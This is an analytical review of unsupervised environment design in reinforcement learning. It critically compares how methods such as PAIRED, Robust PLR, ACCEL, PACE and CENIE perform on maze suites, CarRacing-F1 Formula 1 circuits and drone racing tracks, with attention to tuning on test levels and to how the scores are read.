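In the 2020 comparison, PAIRED could place up to 50 blocks in a maze, but domain randomisation only 25. When Jiang and colleagues gave every method 50 blocks, domain randomisation did well and beat PAIRED. Random mazes with that many blocks apparently contain enough corridors and dead ends for an agent to learn to navigate, even though nothing selects the useful mazes. Domain randomisation's 0% scores in 2020 are therefore weak evidence against random selection itself.

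The larger budget also brought most methods so close to the maximum score that the suite could no longer separate them. After about 500 million steps, domain randomisation and all the methods with replay solved nearly every test maze almost every time. Agents still sometimes failed on Maze and PerfectMaze, but the methods' scores there were similar. Jiang and colleagues called the 50-block setting "too simple of a setting to provide an informative comparison" and based their main results on 25 blocks.

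That was a reasonable choice for comparing methods, but it limits what the main results show. Robust PLR has a clear advantage when the random generator seldom produces anything like a maze. When the generator produces denser levels, random selection does about as well on this suite after enough training. A developer who can raise the block budget may find that easier than using a more elaborate training method. Jiang and colleagues instead see the budget's effect as further evidence that adapting the training levels matters, because their replay methods did well even with 25 blocks. Their argument is strongest for tasks where nobody knows which generator settings to change.

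### Tuning on the test mazes

Before the final runs, researchers choose a method's hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate or the number of stored levels. They usually try several combinations and keep the one that scores best on a set of validation levels. If they also test on those levels, the final score is likely to be too high.

Jiang and colleagues chose their settings by average return on SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and Maze, using three seeds, and then reported results on eight mazes that included these three. For PLR, the search covered two replay rates, three buffer sizes, two values of a sampling parameter and two regret estimates, which makes 24 combinations if they tried them all. Domain randomisation has none of these settings, so it had fewer chances to benefit from the selection.

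Jiang and colleagues did not tune on the other five mazes, but only LargeCorridor and PerfectMaze are new types of level. Maze2, SixteenRooms2 and Labyrinth2 belong to types they had used for tuning. Labyrinth2 is the original labyrinth rotated. An agent that sees only the tiles in front of it gets the same sequence of views in both if its starting position and direction rotate too, and only its compass reading changes. Labyrinth2 therefore tests little beyond whether the agent relies on the compass, and it gives one layout twice the weight in the average.

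The table allows a rough check of how much the tuning mattered. After 250 million steps, Robust PLR leads domain randomisation by 0.27 on the three tuning mazes, 0.27 on their three relatives, and 0.20 on LargeCorridor and PerfectMaze. Rounding and standard errors could account for the difference between 0.27 and 0.20. The overlap does not explain Robust PLR's lead, though it may have inflated it a little.

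The 2020 study avoided this fault by tuning and testing on separate levels, although its comparison of methods was weaker than the 2021 study's. Dennis and colleagues chose PAIRED's settings for the transfer tests using a different maze, a different labyrinth, a layout with nine rooms, and levels with 5 and 40 blocks. They then tested the agents on the six mazes in their results. The validation levels still resemble the test levels, so the tuning favoured agents that do well on labyrinths and rooms in general, but it could not fit the settings to the details of a particular test maze.

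### ACCEL and the larger mazes

In the 2022 study *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, ACCEL's interquartile mean solve rate was nearly perfect, while that of PLR, the next best method, was below 80%. ACCEL started from empty rooms and made small edits, and its training mazes eventually had far more blocks and longer routes than those of the other methods. PLR and domain randomisation used a random generator that placed between 0 and 60 blocks in each maze.

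The methods again trained on different levels, but here that difference is partly the result being studied. ACCEL is meant to find complex levels that random sampling misses, so a higher block count is a sign that it works. The comparison doesn't show whether edited mazes are better for training than random mazes with the same number of blocks. Adding a baseline with a denser random generator would have helped answer that.

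The 2022 study copied its scores for PAIRED and minimax training from the 2021 results, in which both methods had trained for 250 million steps with 25 blocks. The other agents trained for about 350 million steps, and their random generator could place more than twice as many blocks. The gap between ACCEL and PAIRED therefore reflects the training conditions as well as the methods.

Because ACCEL was so near the maximum, the study added a harder test, a 51-by-51-tile version of PerfectMaze with a limit of more than 5,000 steps. The agents had never trained on a grid larger than 15 by 15. On average over five seeds with 100 attempts each, ACCEL's agents solved 53% of these mazes, PLR's solved 25%, and all the other methods failed.

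The successful agents approximately followed the left-hand rule, which means keeping the left hand on the wall while walking. Robust PLR's agents had learned the right-hand version in 2021. In a maze without loops, either version always leads to the goal, and the agent walks each stretch of corridor at most twice. A standard 51-by-51 maze has 1,249 open tiles, so the whole tour takes at most 2,496 forward moves, plus turns. The agent only has to apply the rule at every junction without losing the wall, so it needs no map or memory of where it has been.

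The larger maze is a useful test of whether an agent can follow a wall consistently over thousands of steps, but it doesn't require a new skill. Wall-following also solves Labyrinth and Maze if they have no loops. A high average over a suite with several such mazes could largely reflect wall-following, and the agent might fail in a layout where the goal is not connected to the wall it is following.

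### PACE and the 2026 results

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, introduced a method that scores levels in a new way. PACE (Parameter Change Environment Design) measures how much training on a level changes the parameters of the agent's neural network. It collects an episode on the level, makes a provisional update and computes

S = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / α,

where θ_old and θ_new are the parameters before and after the update and α is the step size. Levels with high scores go into a buffer for replay, as in PLR.

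If J is the agent's expected return on the level, a small update improves J by approximately the gradient of J multiplied by the change in the parameters. If the update is a single step of size α along the gradient, the gradient equals the change divided by α, so the improvement is about ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / α. A larger change would therefore mean that the agent had learned more from the level, and PACE can measure this change without estimating the best achievable return or playing extra episodes.

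Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation relies on idealised assumptions and serves only as motivation. Their agents learn with PPO, which in these experiments made five passes over each batch of data and limited how far the policy could move. The score also ignores whether an update makes the agent better or worse, and a large update caused by chance events in the episode can score as high as one that improves the agent. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the score is useful in practice.

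The maze experiment used ten seeds per method and about 246 million training steps. The table shows solve rates on the 12 test mazes. These include a third binary-tree maze, two sizes of corridor level, and Crossing, which was easy for every method. 16RoomsFD is a second sixteen-room maze, and PerfectMaze (M) appears to be a medium-sized version.

| Test maze | Domain randomisation | PLR | Robust PLR | ACCEL | PACE |
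|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Four Rooms | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SixteenRooms | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 16RoomsFD | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| SmallCorridor | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| LargeCorridor | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Labyrinth | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Labyrinth2 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
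| Maze | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Maze2 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Maze3 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| PerfectMaze (M) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

PACE has an IQM of 0.964, against 0.808 for PLR, the next-best method. Their 95% confidence intervals, 0.800 to 0.997 and 0.607 to 0.950, overlap considerably. PACE's IQM is also closer to a perfect score than its mean is, because the IQM discards the lowest 30 of the 120 scores (ten seeds on each of 12 mazes), and these must include most of PACE's PerfectMaze scores. Yuan and colleagues also report the optimality gap, which here equals 1 minus the mean and is 0.172 for PACE and 0.299 for PLR.

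Five of the 12 levels are labyrinths or binary-tree mazes, and they account for about 60% of PACE's lead over PLR in mean score. PACE still comes first if these related levels are given less influence by averaging within each type first and weighting the six types (rooms, corridors, labyrinths, binary-tree mazes, Crossing and PerfectMaze) equally. It then scores 0.795 to PLR's 0.689, and its lead shrinks slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11.

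Only some pairs of similar levels are redundant. Most methods score about the same on Labyrinth and its rotated copy, but their rankings are almost opposite on the two sixteen-room mazes. ACCEL is best on SixteenRooms and Robust PLR is worst, while on 16RoomsFD Robust PLR is best and ACCEL is second worst. Researchers can therefore remove a rotated copy without losing much information, but they should compare scores before removing other similar-looking levels.

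More seriously, Yuan and colleagues also used the 12 test mazes as validation levels. They searched a grid of 210 combinations of six buffer sizes, five replay probabilities and seven values of a sampling parameter. None of the 12 mazes is therefore a clean test level, whereas at least five of the eight mazes in the 2021 study had played no part in tuning. They also state that they inherited most settings from earlier work. If the other methods kept inherited settings while PACE's came from the search, tuning on the test mazes would have favoured PACE.

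The generated 51-by-51 mazes are a somewhat more independent test, since the description of the search does not list them as validation levels. PACE's agents solved 72.3% of them, well ahead of the other methods. This supports the claim that PACE learned more than how to solve 12 particular layouts. The figure isn't directly comparable with ACCEL's 53% in 2022, because the newer test allowed 3,000 steps instead of more than 5,000 and the agents had trained on different mazes.

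The training mazes were much denser than in any earlier study. The random generator made 100 attempts to place a block, which left about 74 blocks in a typical maze, close to the estimated 72 in Labyrinth and Maze. These two mazes were outside the level space when the block budget was 25 or 50. Here they are inside it, although random sampling would hardly ever produce them. Yuan and colleagues still call them out-of-distribution, as the earlier studies did, but the term now means unlikely rather than impossible.

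ACCEL's IQM fell from close to 1 in the 2022 study to 0.739 in the 2026 rerun, a drop larger than PACE's lead over PLR. For the rerun, Yuan and colleagues used different software and ranked ACCEL's levels by maximum Monte Carlo, whereas the 2022 study describes positive value loss as the score. Either change, or a difference in tuning, could have lowered the result. A small lead over a reimplemented method is therefore weak evidence that the new method is better.

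### How much room the suite has left

On average, PACE's agents fail 17% of their attempts. A little over half of these failures occur on two levels, LargeCorridor and PerfectMaze. The two sixteen-room mazes account for another 22%, and the remaining eight levels account for the rest. Every method scores at least 0.97 on Crossing, so that level can no longer distinguish the methods, and Four Rooms distinguishes them only slightly.

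The low scores on PerfectMaze (M) may leave less room for improvement than they appear to. All five methods score between 0.30 and 0.37, including methods that differ widely elsewhere. Yet the same PACE agents solved 72.3% of larger mazes, 51 tiles wide, when given 3,000 steps. The 250-step limit is a likely reason for the low scores on the smaller version, since an agent that follows the wall may run out of steps before it reaches the goal. Researchers could check this by raising only the step limit. If the solve rate rose sharply, the current level would mainly measure whether the agent happens to take a short enough route.

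PACE has a different weakness on the sixteen-room maze 16RoomsFD, where identical training sometimes produces an agent that cannot solve the maze. Its mean solve rate is 0.728, with a standard deviation of 0.441 between seeds, which is close to the maximum possible for that mean. A spread this large arises when most runs solve the maze almost every time and the others almost never do. Here, roughly seven of the ten runs succeeded and three failed.

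The length of training matters too. In the 50-block experiment of 2021, scores on the suite saturated after about 500 million steps, roughly twice as many as Yuan and colleagues used. Yuan and colleagues trained on different mazes, so the other methods might not have caught up with PACE by 500 million steps. But with scores from only one point in training, it is hard to tell whether PACE leads because it learns faster or because it ends up more robust. Training all five methods until their scores stop rising would show which.

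## The CarRacing-F1 tracks

CarRacing-F1 is a suite of 20 tracks copied from Formula 1 circuits, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in the same 2021 study as their maze results. Their generator cannot produce any of the 20 tracks, so all of them lie outside the training level space, whereas whether a test maze does depends on the block budget. Unlike in the mazes, the agent steers from images and collects rewards all the way round the track, so even a poor driver gets some feedback. Robust PLR had the best average in the 2021 study, and a modified version of PAIRED overtook it in a 2023 study. No agent in either study reliably covered a whole circuit.

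### Training tracks and test circuits

The simulator is an extended version of CarRacing, a driving game from OpenAI's Gym. The agent receives a 96-by-96-pixel colour image of the car and the nearby road from above, with a strip along the bottom showing its latest action and its return so far. It sets the steering, accelerator and brake, and each action lasts eight simulator steps.

Every training track is a closed Bézier curve, a smooth curve shaped by a list of control points. Each track has up to 12 of these points, all within a fixed distance of the centre of the map, and preset limits restrict how sharply the track can bend. Domain randomisation, PLR and Robust PLR choose the points at random. PAIRED's learned generator picks them one at a time from a 10-by-10 grid without reusing a cell. This allows about 5 × 10^23 sequences of 12 points, although different sequences may describe the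 same track.

A track defined by twelve points can have only a limited number of corners, and Jiang and colleagues state that all 20 circuits exceed that limit. They took most of the circuits from recent Formula 1 seasons and added some historical favourites, such as the Nürburgring. The originals were built to challenge professional drivers. This avoids part of the problem with the arcade games, where the programmers modelled their generators on the test levels, although the researchers still chose which circuits to copy.

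CarRacing-F1 leaves out the Japanese and Canadian Grands Prix because the tracks at Suzuka and Montreal overlap. Suzuka is a figure of eight that crosses itself on a bridge, which a flat simulator cannot reproduce. Montreal's circuit doesn't cross itself, but parts of it run close together, so the overlap there presumably comes from the width of the simulated road. The remaining circuits also test agents on stretches of parallel road, among other difficulties, but the omission removes two extreme cases.

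Test episodes can run longer than training episodes, which last at most 1,000 steps. The test limit is 1,500 steps on six of the circuits, 2,000 on ten and 2,500 on four. The 2,500-step limit appears in the study's list of circuits but not in its text, which gives only the other two. The limits do not follow the lengths of the real circuits. Spa-Francorchamps in Belgium is about twice as long as Monaco, yet both have a limit of 1,500 steps, so the copies are apparently not to a common scale.

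### What a return means

The simulator divides each track into L tiles. The agent earns 1000/L points the first time it drives over a tile and loses 0.1 points at every step. If it covers a share c of the tiles in T steps, its return is

R = 1000 × c − 0.1 × T.

Covering the whole track in 1,200 steps therefore earns 1000 − 120 = 880 points. Speed has little effect on the score, because saving 100 steps adds only as many points as covering another 1% of the track. Quite different drives can earn the same score. A car that covers half the track in 600 steps and then leaves the road for good, which ends the episode, scores 440. A slow car that covers 64% of the track before reaching a 2,000-step limit also scores 440.

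The word "step" has two meanings in these experiments. Jiang and colleagues trained each agent for 5 million steps, which they equate with 40 million interactions with the simulator. Each action is repeated for eight simulator steps, so a training step is one decision by the agent. This is consistent with their other settings, since the agent learns from stretches of 125 decisions, or 1,000 simulator steps, which is the limit for a training episode.

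The penalty and the episode limit must count steps in the same unit, which is also the unit of T in the formula. If the limit counted simulator steps but the penalty applied only once per decision, an agent could lose at most 25 points in a 2,000-step episode. PAIRED's average of −119 on the US circuit would then be impossible, because the study describes no other penalty.

An agent that covers every tile therefore scores at least 850 on a circuit with a 1,500-step limit, 800 with 2,000 steps and 750 with 2,500. If an agent's average is below the figure for that circuit, it missed part of the track in at least one attempt, but the average doesn't show how many attempts were incomplete. An average of 835 on Monaco could come from nine full laps at 900 points each and one early crash at 250, or from ten attempts that each missed a few tiles by cutting corners.

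### The 2021 results

Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents with each method and gave each agent ten attempts at every circuit. The table shows their reported mean return, the mean of their 20 per-circuit scores, and the range of track coverage consistent with those scores. The lower end applies if the agent lost almost nothing to the step penalty, and the upper end applies if every attempt ran to its limit.

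| Method | Stated mean | Mean of the 20 circuit scores | Average share of track covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | 534 | 531 | 53–73% |
| PLR | 408 | 404 | 40–60% |
| Domain randomisation | 341 | 342 | 34–54% |
| REPAIRED (PAIRED with replay) | 293 | 295 | 30–49% |
| PAIRED | 19 | 26 | 3–22% |

The two columns of means should agree but differ by up to seven points. The cause is unclear, but the differences are small compared with the gaps between methods and do not change how the methods rank. The calculations below use the circuit scores.

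Robust PLR's lead over each of the other four methods is statistically significant (p < 0.001), and it used half as many updates as PLR. All five methods used the same network design and learning algorithm, so this is a fairly direct comparison of ways to choose training tracks.

Domain randomisation did moderately well, whereas in the same study's sparse mazes its agents never solved the branching ones. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the frequent rewards, which make learning easier, and to random tracks occasionally containing features of the real circuits, such as hairpin bends and parallel stretches of road. Robust PLR replays tracks with more sharp turns than a typical random track, so its agents probably had more practice at the corners that matter on the test circuits.

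Ordinary PLR improved on domain randomisation mainly on the easier circuits. On the Chinese circuit, the hardest for both methods, PLR scored 84 and domain randomisation scored 115. On the US circuit, they scored 243 and 263 respectively. Neither difference is large compared with the standard errors. Robust PLR scored 228 on the Chinese circuit and 381 on the US circuit, so its advantage extends to the harder circuits.

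### Why PAIRED failed

PAIRED's generator can widen the gap between the antagonist's and protagonist's returns with harder tracks on which only the antagonist improves, but easy tracks work just as well if the protagonist drives badly enough. Early in CarRacing training, the generator found tracks that favoured the antagonist. The protagonist fell behind, and after about 2 million steps the tracks became much simpler. Only the antagonist drove these well, so the generator had no incentive to change them.

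By the end of training, the protagonist could no longer drive the original CarRacing tracks, which are easier than the Formula 1 circuits. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* that the protagonist could not even drive simple round tracks that the antagonist had mastered, although both agents trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks.

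This outcome doesn't contradict the minimax-regret theorem, because training had stopped far from an equilibrium. The protagonist would have scored higher on the round tracks by driving like the antagonist.

Part of the difficulty is that the generator is itself hard to train. It places all 12 control points before it receives any reward, so the reward gives little indication of which point made a track useful. Both drivers also keep changing, so a track that separated their scores earlier may not do so later. Adding replay helps, but REPAIRED still scored below domain randomisation.

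### How Mediratta and colleagues repaired it

Mediratta and colleagues tested two remedies. The first is an entropy bonus, a training term that favours policies whose choices remain varied. They applied it to both drivers and the generator, so that the generator would keep producing different tracks instead of settling early on a few.

The second remedy is behavioural cloning, in which one agent learns to imitate another. At regular intervals, an agent with policy π minimises

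L_PPO(π) + β × average over visited states s of D_KL( π′(·|s) ‖ π(·|s) ),

where L_PPO is its ordinary training loss, π′ is the other driver's policy and β sets the weight of the imitation. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two policies' probabilities for each action differ, and is zero when they match. In the one-way version only the protagonist imitates the antagonist. In the two-way version each imitates the other.

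The table shows the mean return over the 20 circuits, with ten training runs per method.

| Method | Mean return |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 |
| PAIRED with one-way cloning | 129 |
| PAIRED with two-way cloning | 220 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus and one-way cloning | 386 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 498 |
| Robust PLR | 531 |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus and two-way cloning | 641 |

The entropy bonus accounts for most of the improvement. Alone, it raised PAIRED's mean score by 472 points, bringing it close to Robust PLR's. One-way cloning more directly helps a protagonist that has fallen behind, but it added only about 100 points alone and lowered the score when combined with the bonus. A likely reason is that imitation doesn't stop the generator from proposing simple, round tracks, so the protagonist mainly learns to drive those.

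Why two-way cloning works so much better with the bonus is less clear. Perhaps, when each driver copies the other, neither keeps a lasting advantage for the generator to exploit, but the experiments do not isolate this mechanism. The benefit also does not carry over to the mazes, where, with a budget of 25 blocks, the entropy bonus with two-way cloning solved 39% of attempts, against 59% with one-way cloning and 64% for Robust PLR.

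The best version of PAIRED beat Robust PLR on 19 of the 20 circuits. Its largest gains were 287 points on the US circuit and 284 on the Chinese circuit. The Robust PLR and original PAIRED scores match the 2021 results circuit by circuit, so Mediratta and colleagues evidently reused them. Reusing the scores does not make the comparison unfair, but the new methods were also tuned over many settings. If the researchers tried every listed combination, they compared 20 settings for the entropy bonus and 200 for each form of cloning.

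### AttentionAgent and the individual circuits

In their 2021 study, Jiang and colleagues also tested AttentionAgent, then the best available driver for CarRacing, which Tang, Nguyen and Ha had published in 2020. It uses self-attention to focus on selected parts of the image. AttentionAgent averaged 477, compared with 534 for Robust PLR. Jiang and colleagues present this as a win for a simpler driver with better training tracks.

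Robust PLR used far less training than AttentionAgent, which took 8.2 billion steps with a population of 256 agents. Jiang and colleagues put Robust PLR's training at less than 0.25% of that, but this figure seems to count only the 20 million interactions it learned from. Counting all 40 million, the share is about 0.5%.

Because retraining AttentionAgent would have taken so much compute, Jiang and colleagues tested the one set of network weights that its developers had released. The comparison is therefore between ten runs of Robust PLR and a single run of AttentionAgent. The two drivers also differ in their networks and learning algorithms. Jiang and colleagues attribute Robust PLR's gains purely to its choice of training tracks. That is justified for its 189-point lead over domain randomisation, which used the same driver, but not for its lead over AttentionAgent.

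The next table gives the scores for each circuit. "Improved PAIRED" is the version with the entropy bonus and two-way cloning.

| Circuit | Step limit | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | AttentionAgent (one run) | Improved PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1,500 | 484 | 692 | 826 | 779 |
| Austria | 1,500 | 409 | 615 | 511 | 759 |
| Bahrain | 2,500 | 298 | 590 | 372 | 631 |
| Belgium | 1,500 | 328 | 474 | 668 | 587 |
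| Brazil | 2,000 | 309 | 455 | 145 | 557 |
| China | 2,500 | 115 | 228 | 344 | 512 |
| France | 2,000 | 279 | 478 | 153 | 604 |
| Germany | 2,000 | 274 | 499 | 214 | 532 |
| Hungary | 2,000 | 465 | 708 | 769 | 739 |
| Italy | 1,500 | 461 | 625 | 798 | 781 |
| Malaysia | 2,500 | 236 | 400 | 300 | 520 |
| Mexico | 2,000 | 458 | 712 | 580 | 697 |
| Monaco | 1,500 | 268 | 486 | 835 | 605 |
| Netherlands | 2,000 | 328 | 419 | 131 | 612 |
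| Portugal | 2,500 | 324 | 483 | 606 | 622 |
| Russia | 1,500 | 382 | 649 | 732 | 668 |
| Singapore | 2,000 | 336 | 566 | 276 | 644 |
| Spain | 2,000 | 433 | 622 | 759 | 682 |
| UK | 2,000 | 393 | 538 | 729 | 621 |
| USA | 2,000 | 263 | 381 | −192 | 668 |

AttentionAgent beat Robust PLR on exactly half of the circuits. On Monaco it scored 835 to Robust PLR's 486. On the US circuit it scored −192, close to the minimum of −200. By the formula above, it covered less than 1% of that track on average while the penalty accumulated for nearly the whole episode. Without this circuit, Robust PLR's lead in the overall mean shrinks from 53 points to 26.

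Other ways of combining the same scores lead to different conclusions. AttentionAgent has the higher median, 546 to 519, so it did better on a typical circuit. But on each agent's four worst circuits, Robust PLR averaged 357 and AttentionAgent 59, a gap much larger than the difference in their overall means. A developer who needs a driver that copes with every circuit would therefore prefer Robust PLR, while someone who could choose the circuit in advance might well prefer AttentionAgent.

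The ranking also depends on which circuits are included. On the six circuits with a 1,500-step limit, AttentionAgent had the highest mean score at 728, ahead of improved PAIRED at 697 and Robust PLR at 590. On the ten circuits with a 2,000-step limit, AttentionAgent averaged 356 and Robust PLR 538.

Improved PAIRED is more consistent than either. Its lowest score on any circuit is 512, although AttentionAgent beat it on eight circuits. Every score in the table is below the minimum an agent would get for covering the whole track within the limit. Better agents could therefore still have scored much higher on the suite in 2023, whereas most methods were already close to the maximum on the easiest mazes.

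### The worst of ten attempts

To measure robustness more directly, Jiang and colleagues took each agent's lowest return from ten attempts at a circuit and averaged these minimums over the ten training runs. Robust PLR had higher average minimums than the other methods on many circuits, including the difficult Russian and US ones. Jiang and colleagues take this as further evidence of the benefits of the minimax-regret property.

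The minimum over attempts is useful because an average can hide occasional crashes. It does not test minimax regret, which concerns a policy's worst level, because it takes the worst attempt on a fixed level. The attempts probably differ because the agent samples its steering, acceleration and braking from probability distributions that its network outputs. A low minimum therefore indicates an unlucky or unsteady drive.

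Robust PLR averaged over 100 points more than PLR, so its minimums would tend to be higher even if both methods were equally erratic. Separate evidence that an agent is steadier would require a smaller gap between its average and its minimum, or a count of how often it left the track early.

### The three tuning circuits

Jiang and colleagues used the Italian, Singapore and German circuits as validation levels and then included them in the final test, as they had done with three of the mazes. They first used these circuits to choose the driver's general settings, such as the learning rate, by training agents with domain randomisation. They then used them to choose PLR's replay settings from 96 possible combinations, and used the best ones for Robust PLR and REPAIRED as well. Mediratta and colleagues chose their settings on the same three circuits.

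The scores for each circuit make it possible to leave these three out.

| Method | All 20 circuits | 3 tuning circuits | Other 17 circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved PAIRED | 641 | 652 | 639 |
| Robust PLR | 531 | 563 | 525 |
| AttentionAgent | 478 | 429 | 486 |
| PLR | 404 | 454 | 395 |
| Domain randomisation | 342 | 357 | 340 |
| REPAIRED | 295 | 306 | 293 |
| PAIRED | 26 | 21 | 27 |

The methods rank in the same order when the three tuning circuits are removed. Robust PLR leads domain randomisation by 186 points on the other 17 circuits and 206 on the tuning circuits, so the overlap explains very little of its lead. The result for ordinary PLR is less secure, because its lead over domain randomisation is 97 points on the tuning circuits but only 55 on the rest. This difference is consistent with the search having fitted PLR's settings to those circuits, although three circuits are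 too few to rule out chance. Removing them also narrows the gap between Robust PLR and AttentionAgent, whose developers had no part in this tuning, from 53 points to 39.

Excluding the three Formula 1 circuits used for tuning from the final test does not remove all their influence on the results. Nobody selected settings by their scores on the other 17 circuits, but settings that suit three Formula 1 circuits probably suit the other 17 better than they would suit a rally course, for example. The tuning therefore still used information about the kind of track on which the agents would be tested. A stricter design would have tuned only on generated tracks or the original CarRacing tracks and kept all 20 circuits for the final test.

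### Why inexpressible tracks can still be drivable

Jiang and colleagues warn that transfer depends on how well the level space matches the target. This applies to CarRacing too, but the match there is closer than the term "out-of-distribution" suggests. The agent sees only the road near the car, so it never needs to recognise a whole circuit. If training has included enough hairpins, bends and straights, a longer track may consist mostly of familiar pieces in a new order.

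A longer track can still lower the score, even if every corner is of a familiar kind. An agent that has a 97% chance of getting through each corner and cannot recover from a mistake would complete a track of ten corners in 74% of attempts, but a track of 20 corners in only 54%. The results are consistent with such an effect. Robust PLR averaged 590 on the circuits with the shortest limit, 538 on those with the middle limit and 425 on those with the longest. The larger step penalty can explain at most 100 points of the 165-point drop from the shortest limit to the longest.

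The real circuits differ from the training tracks in both length and shape, so researchers cannot tell from the suite which difference lowers an agent's score. They could test this by joining pieces of generated tracks into courses as long as the Formula 1 copies. If an agent scored as badly on those courses, its main weakness would be accumulated errors. If it did much better, the shapes of the real circuits would be the more likely cause of its low scores.

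The control points vary only the shape of the road, so however well a method selects among them, they cannot prepare an agent for a change in the surface, for instance. Jiang later extended the simulator so that each tile could be covered in black ice with probability q, and q can vary between tracks. Grip then varies across the level space, but only because someone thought to include it. Tests on physical vehicles involve many such differences at once.

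### Later use of the circuits

Other researchers have since reused the circuits, but not always in a way that allows comparison with the 2021 scores. *MAESTRO* (2023) used all 20 for two-car races. The first car to reach a tile earns 1000/n points and the second earns 500/n, where n is the number of tiles, so a car's return also depends on its opponent. *Diversity Induced Environment Design via Self-Play* (2023) reported single-car results on only some of the circuits, which is a weakness because the ranking can change a lot depending on which circuits are included.

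The most recent substantial single-car result comes from Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, who used all 20 circuits and trained for about 5.5 million steps. Their method, CENIE, favours training levels that lead the agent into unfamiliar situations as well as levels with high regret. It keeps a record of the agent's recent observations and actions and fits a probability model to them. If the agent's run on a candidate level consists of the situation–action pairs x_1, …, x_T, the level's novelty is

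−(1/T) × Σ_t log p(x_t),

where p is the probability density under the fitted model. Novelty is high when the run contains many situations and actions that the recent record makes unlikely. The chance of replaying a level is then α × P_N + (1 − α) × P_R, where P_N favours novel levels, P_R favours levels with high estimated regret, and α sets the balance.

Adding CENIE to Robust PLR gave the best interquartile mean and the smallest optimality gap of the methods compared, and Teoh and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best other method on every circuit. Its stored training tracks had the same or slightly higher estimated regret than those of plain Robust PLR, even though it gave regret less weight. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the agent predicts future reward less accurately in unfamiliar situations, which raises the regret estimate. If so, some of the regret that Robust PLR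 estimates may actually be novelty.

The result supports using novelty alongside regret, but it doesn't show that the method produces the best agent on these tracks. The baselines were domain randomisation, minimax training, the original PAIRED, Robust PLR and an earlier diversity-based method, but not the improved PAIRED of 2023. Teoh and colleagues also rescaled the returns on each circuit before combining them, because the step limits differ, so their combined scores can't be compared with the earlier mean of 641.

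CarRacing-F1 was still in use in 2025, but there is little sign of new results since. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (December 2025) describes the two-car test in almost the same words as *MAESTRO* and probably presents the same experiments. *Transfer Learning for Customized Car Racing Environments* (Arockiaraj, Chang and Yee, 2026) also studies transfer in CarRacing, but its agents train on one circuit instead of a generated range, then race on other customised circuits, sometimes after further training. It therefore addresses a different question from the one CarRacing-F1 was built to test.

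## Racing drones and simulated cars on unseen tracks

A racing drone that hits a gate may be destroyed, whereas a simulated car that leaves a CarRacing-F1 circuit only loses points. In *Environment as Policy* (2025), Wang, Xing and colleagues trained a drone controller on automatically varied tracks, then flew it on unseen ones in simulation and in reality. The Learn-to-Race challenge, a 2022 contest for simulated cars, also held out one track for testing, but its training tracks were copies of real circuits.

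### How Environment as Policy varies the tracks

A drone track is a series of gates that the drone must fly through in order. The controller receives the drone's orientation and motion, its last command, and the relative positions of the next two gates. It is rewarded for approaching and passing gates, and is penalized for crashing, rotating fast or changing its commands abruptly.

Training starts with 100 copies of an oval track with eight gates. A second learned policy, the environment policy, then alters each copy separately, based on the gates' positions and how far off-centre the drone passed through each one. At each step it can shift a gate by up to 1 m along either horizontal axis and 0.2 m vertically, and turn it by up to 6 degrees. These changes accumulate, so the copies gradually become different tracks. If the drone never completes a track during three consecutive evaluations,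 the program resets that track to the oval.

After each round of training, the program ranks the 100 tracks by how many gates the drone passed, with rank 1 the easiest. For a track of rank k, the environment policy earns

- R × k/50 if k is below 50,
- R if k is between 50 and 90,
- R × (100 − k)/10 if k is above 90,

where R is a constant. It therefore earns most for tracks that are harder than the median but not among the hardest tenth. Apart from ties, the 100 rewards always add up to 70R, however hard the tracks are as a group, so the environment policy gains nothing by making all of them harder at once. The method also makes no estimate of regret, so the minimax-regret theorem does not apply to it. It is closer to SFL, which also favours levels of intermediate difficulty.

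### The six test tracks

Wang and colleagues chose the six test tracks themselves and credit no outside designer. Figure 8, Kidney and Big S are flat, while 3D Figure 8, 3D Big S and Twist have gates at different heights. Training tracks always have eight gates because the environment policy cannot add or remove any, so most of the test tracks are outside the training level space. But the controller receives only the next two gates, so its inputs on these tracks may still resemble those from training.

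The table shows simulated lap times in seconds. Every method completed a given track either in all of its attempts or in none.

| Track | Trained on that track | Domain randomisation | Particle filter | Environment as Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 8 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 5.13 | 4.75 |
| Kidney | 4.26 | 4.98 | Failed | 4.94 |
| Big S | 9.25 | Failed | Failed | 7.51 |
| 3D Figure 8 | 5.01 | Failed | 5.65 | 5.86 |
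| 3D Big S | 10.19 | Failed | Failed | 9.76 |
| Twist | 7.44 | Failed | Failed | 10.20 |

A controller trained only on the oval failed on all six tracks. Domain randomisation started from the same oval and drew gate shifts at random from the same range as the environment policy, and its controller completed two tracks. This comparison is a fair test of the environment policy because the two methods differ only in how they choose the shifts. A controller trained with the particle filter, an earlier way of sampling training environments, also completed two. However, Wang and colleagues do not report using more than one seed per method.

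In real flight, the same controller completed nine laps on each of the six tracks. If every lap had the same independent chance of failure, these 54 successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 5%. A simulated test with moving gates gives a better idea of the safety margin. When two gates on the Figure 8 track slid up to 2 m either way at 0.6 m/s, the controller completed every attempt, but at 0.75 m/s it completed 31%.

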